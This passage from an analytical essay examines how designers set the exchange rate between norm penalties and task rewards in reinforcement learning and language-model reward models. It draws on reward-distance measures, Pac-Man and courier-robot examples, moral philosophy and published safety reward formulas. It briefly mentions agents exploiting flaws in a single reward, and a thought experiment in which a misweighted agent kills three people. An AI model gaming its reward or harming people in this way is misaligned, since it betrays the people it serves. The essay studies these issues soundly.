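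Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in when the true reward is hard to consult. The makers build the stand-in from answers to a limited number of questions, then compare other rewards with it. A reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. For the courier, the questions would have to cover lateness and flower beds together, like those put to the resident. Otherwise the stand-in's exchange rate between the two would also be arbitrary.

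Where there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues would group learned rewards by distance and trust the larger groups more, because several methods arrived at similar results. Such agreement is reasonable evidence about which acts a norm forbids but poor evidence about the size of a penalty, since teams could agree only because they normalised their penalties in the same way.

Even without a reference, the makers can learn before any training that the choice of penalty matters. Penalties of 1 and 10 both fit the strollers' behaviour, but the distance between the resulting totals is 0.84, so the choice is worth discussing with the resident.

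### Removing shaping before normalising

STARC's first two steps are also useful for setting a scale. When MORAL divides by the expert's return, shaping alone can change the scaled penalty. If the makers standardise the penalty first, all versions that differ only by shaping or redistribution become the same function, and dividing by its size gives the same scaled penalty.

This also prevents the division by zero that a perfectly obedient expert causes, because a standardised penalty has size zero only if it ranks all policies equally. If the makers calculate V for a fixed policy and use a fixed sample of moves, the scale doesn't drift as the robot's behaviour improves, unlike PopArt's.

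The makers still have to choose how to measure size. If they standardise and normalise both the task reward and the small penalty from the single-choice example, then add them with a weight of 1, they get these exchange rates.

| Measure of size | Exchange rate |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.5 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.7 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.5 |
| Best return minus worst return | 2.0 |

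The shortcut earns 1 more than the long route, so the courier stays out of the garden in every row. With a weight of 0.6, the courier would trespass only in the first and third rows. All four measures satisfy STARC's conditions, and the guarantees give no reason to prefer any of them for setting a penalty.

The sample of situations matters even more. The exchange rate of 1.7 weights the three options equally, but the rate rises to 5.2 if the shortcut makes up only 1% of the sample and the other two options share the rest. Estimation adds another error in large environments. Skalse and colleagues think their robot-arm distances were too high because noise always adds to a sum of absolute values. Noise would inflate the measured size of a penalty in the same way, and dividing by that size would make the penalty too small.

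### Distances between language-model rewards

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to rewards that language models write or contain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises the code after seeing the results. The paper notes that most of these functions are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjust the weights, which is what the courier's makers do by hand. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the average EPIC distance between the language model's rewards and the benchmark's own reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

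Over five rounds of revising the code, its distance from the benchmark's reward fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The distance also didn't predict how well the robots did. Its rank correlation with score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four others. These results are much less favourable than the one in PointMaze. One reason may be that the sample contained only moves by a competent policy, and Mirage looked almost perfect on that kind of narrow sample. Another may be that the benchmark's reward is only one of many that teach the task. In either case, a designer who chose weights to minimise the distance would not have found the best robots.

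*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to evaluate vision-language models that score a robot's progress from images. Fine-tuning brought their scores substantially closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC ignores scale, the scores could still be on a different scale from the true reward.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) apply a STARC score to text. They trained language models to be less toxic, then tried to recover the reward used in training by comparing the models' answers before and after. Their method focuses more on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or almost equally, and it came closer to the true reward than standard methods. Their version of the score measures the error that remains after the best rescaling and shift, so it can't show whether the recovered reward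 has the right scale. Scale matters because the training algorithm adds the toxicity reward to a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. An otherwise correct reward that is ten times too small would get a perfect score but change the model much less than the true reward.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had several existing reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, and found that their scores had very different scales and ranges. The paper compares the models by how similarly they rank the answers, which is sensible when the scores have no common unit. But if a developer replaces one safety scorer with another that ranks every answer identically, and keeps the old weight, the exchange rate between norm penalties and task rewards may change by a factor of several, and comparing rankings would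 not detect it.

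## Whether any method avoids a moral judgement

Every method of setting the exchange rate between norm penalties and task rewards leaves something for a person to choose, and that choice affects how much task reward a violation is worth. Designers therefore can't treat the rate as a technical constant that nobody has to defend. This is true even of matching two norms or equalising two variances, which an engineer can do without thinking about how bad a violation is. A new safety scorer can also change the rate without anyone intending it.

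### What a ghost costs under each method

Pac-Man allows a rough comparison. Eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, and the last column shows how many points a violation cancels.

| Method | What someone still has to choose | Price of eating one ghost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the size of the weights | the measure of size: largest value, L2 norm or L1 norm | 500, 713 or 930 |
| Matching the ranges of returns | which games count as best and worst | 668, or 918 if the worst game includes 1,000 wasted steps |
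| Running normalisation | which behaviour supplies the statistics | changes as the agent learns |
| Equal votes | the options counted in the variance, and the credences | 200 if the only options are eating one ghost and sparing it |
| Asking people | whom to ask, and about which trade-offs | depends on the answers |
| Searching for a penalty | the ranking, and how steeply it favours higher norms | 1,637 |
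| Strict priority | the ranking | anything above the largest possible gain, such as 2,300 |
| A limit | how many ghosts Pac-Man may eat | about 200 if it uses its whole allowance |

(The figures for equal votes and limits ignore the time and risk of chasing a ghost.)

The penalties of 500, 713 and 930 come from Noothigattu and colleagues' maze, which has more dots and a higher top score than the one in which Neufeld and colleagues' search arrived at 1,637. The 930 penalty is 43% of the top score in its maze, and the 1,637 penalty is 91% of the top score in the other. Noothigattu and colleagues also mixed two policies rather than subtracting 930 points from the score. If we ignore future rewards, this mixing amounts to a penalty of 930 × λ / (1 − λ), which is about 260 at λ = 0.22, where their agent had almost stopped eating ghosts.

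A Pac-Man agent that looks only one step ahead and knows a ghost is protected would spare it whether the penalty was 500, 713, 930 or 1,637 points. The size of the penalty matters when the agent is unsure whether the ghost is protected. It would then eat the ghost if the chance of a violation was below 40% with a penalty of 500, 28% with 713, 22% with 930 and 12% with 1,637. An engineer who picks the L1 norm over the L2 norm is therefore also deciding, probably without noticing, how likely a violation must be before the agent spares the ghost.

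Part of the problem is technical. If a learning algorithm produces penalties ten times too large, the engineer can divide the weight by ten without making a moral judgement. But someone still has to decide how large the weighted penalty should be.

People who argue about the exchange rate between norm penalties and task rewards may disagree about three separate things: whether a correct rate exists, whether people could learn it from human data, and who has the right to set it. A flower bed might be worth exactly 43 minutes of a customer's time even if no study could show it. And a town council can fairly set the fine for trespassing without believing that the fine measures how wrong trespassing is.

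### The case for weighing

Philosophers who favour weighing norms against other considerations can point out that most moral theories already do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of killing one innocent person to save others. This seems wrong if it would save two strangers, but presumably permissible if it would save a billion people. Anyone who accepts both judgements has weighed a right against a number of lives, even if they can't say at what number their answer changes. By the same reasoning, a courier carrying insulin to a patient in danger should cross the garden.

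Weighing values doesn't require a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, but notes that one may still be better than the other. We might be able to rank them, or to say only roughly how far apart they are. She adds that Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that a stipulated currency might be good enough for practical purposes. A designer could defend an exchange rate between norm penalties and task rewards on the same grounds.

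A rate that never varies is harder to defend. A fixed penalty for every trespass assumes atomism, the view that a reason has the same weight in every situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rival view, holism, may now have the advantage in the debate. Holists say that a promise made under coercion may be no reason to do anything, and that someone's need for help is a stronger reason when nobody else is around. A holist would want the penalty to disappear if the owner had invited the courier in, and to increase if the flowers were for tomorrow's wedding.

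Adding penalties together can also count the same harm twice. An act that causes severe pain also causes pain, and both facts are reasons against it, but they shouldn't both count in full. One defence of addition therefore limits it to basic reasons that don't overlap, with the context held fixed. Separate penalties for "entering a garden" and "entering private property" would break that condition because they overlap.

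### Norms that exclude weighing

Other philosophers think some norms limit which reasons we may act on. Joseph Raz called such norms exclusionary reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that you will consider only what is best for your daughter when you spend a bonus. You then see an espresso machine you would enjoy very much. Your enjoyment is still a reason to buy it, but the promise means you may not act on that reason.

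For the courier, a norm of this kind would exclude time saved from the decision whenever a route crosses a playground. This differs from a very large finite penalty, which a large enough time saving could still outweigh. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* opposes extending the idea to moral reasons, and argues that outweighing and disabling give a more attractive account of moral motivation. On that view, the danger to children would outweigh the minutes saved.

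A related tradition objects to putting a price on some things at all. Kant distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity, and held that only things with a price can be measured on a common scale. Raz describes someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he thinks the indignation people usually feel at such an offer reflects a belief that companionship and money can't be compared, and that holding this belief is part of being capable of companionship. But he denies that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean people who chose the money were acting against reason. Strict priority wouldn't capture his view, because it ranks one value above the other.

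Absolute norms also face cases in which obeying them is disastrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* considers a hidden nuclear device that will kill a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Absolutists accept that the torture is still wrong. Threshold deontologists hold that the norm applies until the consequences are bad enough, but they have to explain why the threshold is a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. If the number of people at risk were one short of the threshold, it might even be permissible to put one more person in danger, because the torture would then be allowed and would save everyone.

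In one version of threshold deontology, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it is higher for stepping on a baby than for stepping on a snail. This version may permit and forbid the same acts as a theory that adds up consequences and gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. In a reward function, that extra weight would be a norm penalty. A designer who forbids weighing norms against rewards can therefore avoid choosing a penalty size only by deciding which norms are absolute, and any exception for disasters again requires a penalty size or a threshold.

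### Values without a common unit

Suppose the resident can't say whether it is better to get a parcel 40 minutes sooner by a shortcut through the garden or to keep the flowers. If the two outcomes were equally good, saving one more minute would make the shortcut better. But she still can't say which is better when the shortcut saves 41 minutes, so neither outcome seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Raz's original example compares careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

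A weighted sum can't represent her attitude. If the two routes have the same total, the extra minute breaks the tie, and if they don't, the sum already ranks one above the other. Whether this is a defect depends on why she is unsure. She may not know the true rate. It may be vague which outcome is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Others think no comparison holds at all.

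More information about the rate would settle the matter only if the resident doesn't know it. Otherwise, a range of rates may be defensible, and picking one isn't a measurement. Her answers can't easily show which explanation is right, because she might waver over both 40 and 41 minutes under any of them. The same problem makes the kidney studies harder to interpret, since people's answers were least stable near a tie. Some of that instability may be noise around a true rate, and some may arise because there is no true rate.

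The courier's makers still have a good reason to pick one rate and keep it. Suppose the courier refuses to trespass on Monday, when trespassing would save 50 minutes, but trespasses on Tuesday to save 30. Each choice might be defensible by itself, but together they save 30 minutes with one trespass, when the opposite choices would have saved 50 minutes, also with one trespass. Chang suggests that when the reasons we are given run out, we can commit ourselves to an option and so create a new reason to stick to it. The makers could adopt a rate in this way, provided they present it as a commitment and not as a discovery.

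### Morality as one more reward

Knoks and Slavkovik object to the way designers represent morality. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies the structure that morality shares with other standards, such as those of self-interest. To illustrate, they treat an agent's ordinary reward as its self-interest. They argue that morality needs its own reward function because what is best for the agent can be morally wrong. They therefore reject the learned reward in the Pac-Man study, which mixed points for dots with a penalty for ghosts.

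Even a separate moral reward seems too simple to them. There are usually several kinds of reasons for and against an action, so we should expect them to be "something more than mere numbers, which can always be added up". They therefore prefer Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' later work, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. But they object that the ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other situations the promise may matter more than the other person's welfare. They also object that the agent's own goal can rank above some moral values, so the agent sometimes takes the less moral option.

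A thought experiment by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman shows how the reward values someone chooses can decide whether an agent kills. The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing three people if killing is right. The best policy is to ask first. But if asking were impossible, a wrong choice earned nothing, and the agent considered both views equally likely, killing would have an expected reward of 1.5 and baking 0.5, so the agent would kill three people.

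The best reply to Knoks and Slavkovik is that designers can keep the moral reward separate for judging an agent and still add it to the task reward for training. Unlike the Pac-Man weights, a clean norm penalty lets an observer check how well a policy does morally at any exchange rate. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that their criterion need not be decisive. In addition, a courier robot has no self-interest. The parcel matters to a customer, and morality can take the customer's interests into account, so at least part of the conflict between task and norm lies within morality, where weighing is common.

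If the conflict is between morality and something else, philosophers disagree about whether anything can settle it. Some believe in a supreme standpoint that takes every kind of reason into account. Normative pluralists deny that there is one. If they are right, no weighting of morality against the task is correct, but the robot will still take one route or the other.

### The critique from virtue

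Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit its flaws. They add that moral objectives usually lack a common scale, so any combined reward is sensitive to how designers scale its parts. They would rather train agents to have virtues, meaning habits that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

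One of the methods they recommend starts with a "virtue prior", a simple policy that shows good conduct without solving the task. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the prior's.

Suppose the prior takes the shortcut through the garden 5% of the time, and the shortcut gains 4. As long as the result is below 1, the courier's best probability of trespassing is

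0.05 + 4 / (2λ).

With λ = 10 the courier trespasses on 25% of trips, and with λ = 100 on 7%. If the designer then multiplies the task rewards by ten, the rate returns to 25%. The method therefore has the same scale problem as a norm penalty. It also treats the garden and a crowd of children alike, unless the prior or the penalty distinguishes between them.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that λ is a "dial" between competence at the task and moral conformity. They also ask whether any design can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that the problem may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself. Their objection to hidden trade-offs still holds, but designers can meet much of it by reporting the task return and the violations separately. Their proposal to test whether an agent still behaves well when its incentives change would be just as useful for an agent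 with a norm penalty.

### When the environment changes

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, shows how much a computed weight can depend on the environment. In the thesis, a simulated robot delivers a parcel across a river. It should rescue people who fall in and avoid pushing anyone off a bridge. The thesis used Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' algorithm to find the smallest weight that guarantees ethical behaviour.

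| Set-up | Smallest sufficient weight |
| --- | --- |
| First world, one fixed starting point | 0.53 |
| First world, any starting point | 3.56 |
| Second world, people fall in from the shore | 1.95 |
| Second world, people fall in from a bridge | 2.2 |
| Third world, a person blocks the left bridge | 1.95 |
| Third world, a person blocks the right bridge | 2.49 |

A rescue matters equally in all these set-ups. The weight of 3.56 comes from a case where the robot is about to deliver its parcel and has to turn back to save someone.

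When the danger spot moved from the shore to the bridge, a robot trained with the old weight rescued only 61 of 791 people. A new robot trained with a recalculated weight rescued all 817. This doesn't prove that the old weight was too low, because the first robot had learned to go to the old spot and the second had fresh training. A designer could also have used a weight of 2.5 in both versions of the second and third worlds, because any weight above the minimum works.

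The thesis proposes a useful standard, "moral robustness", under which an agent's behaviour should change in proportion to morally significant changes in its circumstances. By that standard, the penalty for a trespass should change if the owner invites the courier in, but not because rush orders become more common or someone adds a capsule to Pac-Man's maze. Ranges, variances, computed minimum weights and limits can all fail this test. A rate that people state in minutes and flower beds is more likely to pass, if the makers ask again when something relevant changes.

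### Sudden changes of behaviour

An agent that maximises a total can change its behaviour abruptly, as Noothigattu and colleagues' agent did when λ rose from 0.215 to 0.22. The thesis argues, without testing it, that such an agent might stop putting one duty first if the chance of drowning rose from 10% to 11% per step, although that increase is probably too small to matter morally.

Its own robot avoids such jumps because it learns a fixed rule that rescue takes priority over not pushing people off the bridge. The robot was tested in 1,000 runs, each beginning with a conflict between the two duties.

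| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues in time | People pushed off the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The behaviour is stable, but at 30% the robot endangers about as many people as before while making little more than half as many rescues. The thesis treats the robot's disregard for probabilities as a possible weakness.

A sudden switch isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent's options have almost the same total at the point where it switches, so if the exchange rate is right, switching slightly too early or too late makes little difference to the total. But if the rate came from an arbitrary choice of norm, nobody can justify the point at which the agent switches. Threshold deontology faces the same objection. The virtue penalty makes the change smoother, but it does so by having the courier trespass slightly more often as the gain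 rises.

### Who may set the rate

The robot in the thesis learns its priorities from a "moral judge", which is currently a program with fixed rules. The thesis favours having people take over this role, but warns that no individual or group should impose its own convictions on everyone else. Relying on public opinion is also a problem, because popular approval would then be the only basis for the robot's morality. The thesis suggests methods from the study of voting, advice from ethicists, and a starting set of principles that many ethical theories support, but someone would still have to choose the voting rule and the ethicists.

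The courier's makers are poorly placed to decide alone, because their company profits from every shortcut. Garden owners who never order parcels would have the opposite bias, because delays don't affect them. Including both groups would give the people who bear the burdens a say in the rate, which no calculation from the numbers in a reward function can do. It still wouldn't prove that the resulting rate was correct.

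### What published reward formulas reveal

To work out how much task reward would offset a violation, an outsider needs to know how the developer combines the rewards, what scores typical compliant and violating answers receive, and whether any normalisation follows. Developers have published some of this information.

In Meta's account of Llama 2, an answer to an ordinary prompt is scored on helpfulness unless its safety score is below 0.15, in which case the safety score is used instead. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 therefore loses 0.76 if its helpfulness score is 0.90, loses 0.06 if it is 0.20, and gains 0.04 if it is 0.10, so the rule sets no single penalty for a given safety score. Meta also reported how accurate the threshold is, but those figures can't justify it without a judgement about how many harmless answers a developer should be willing to penalise to catch one more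 unsafe answer.

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 multiplies the helpfulness reward by a safety score, so a violation scored at 0.8 reduces the reward by 20% and one scored at 0.64 reduces it by 36%. The formula is the same in both cases, so the moral judgement lies in the grading instructions and in how the grader applies them. Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF's limit of −3, but its meaning depends on the cost model's scale, which their training partly determined.

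The public would learn little from a list of weights. It would be more useful for developers to state how much helpfulness it takes to offset one violation of each kind, and how much that amount varies between prompts. They could also state who chose the trade-off and what alternatives they considered, so that people who disagree would know what to object to.
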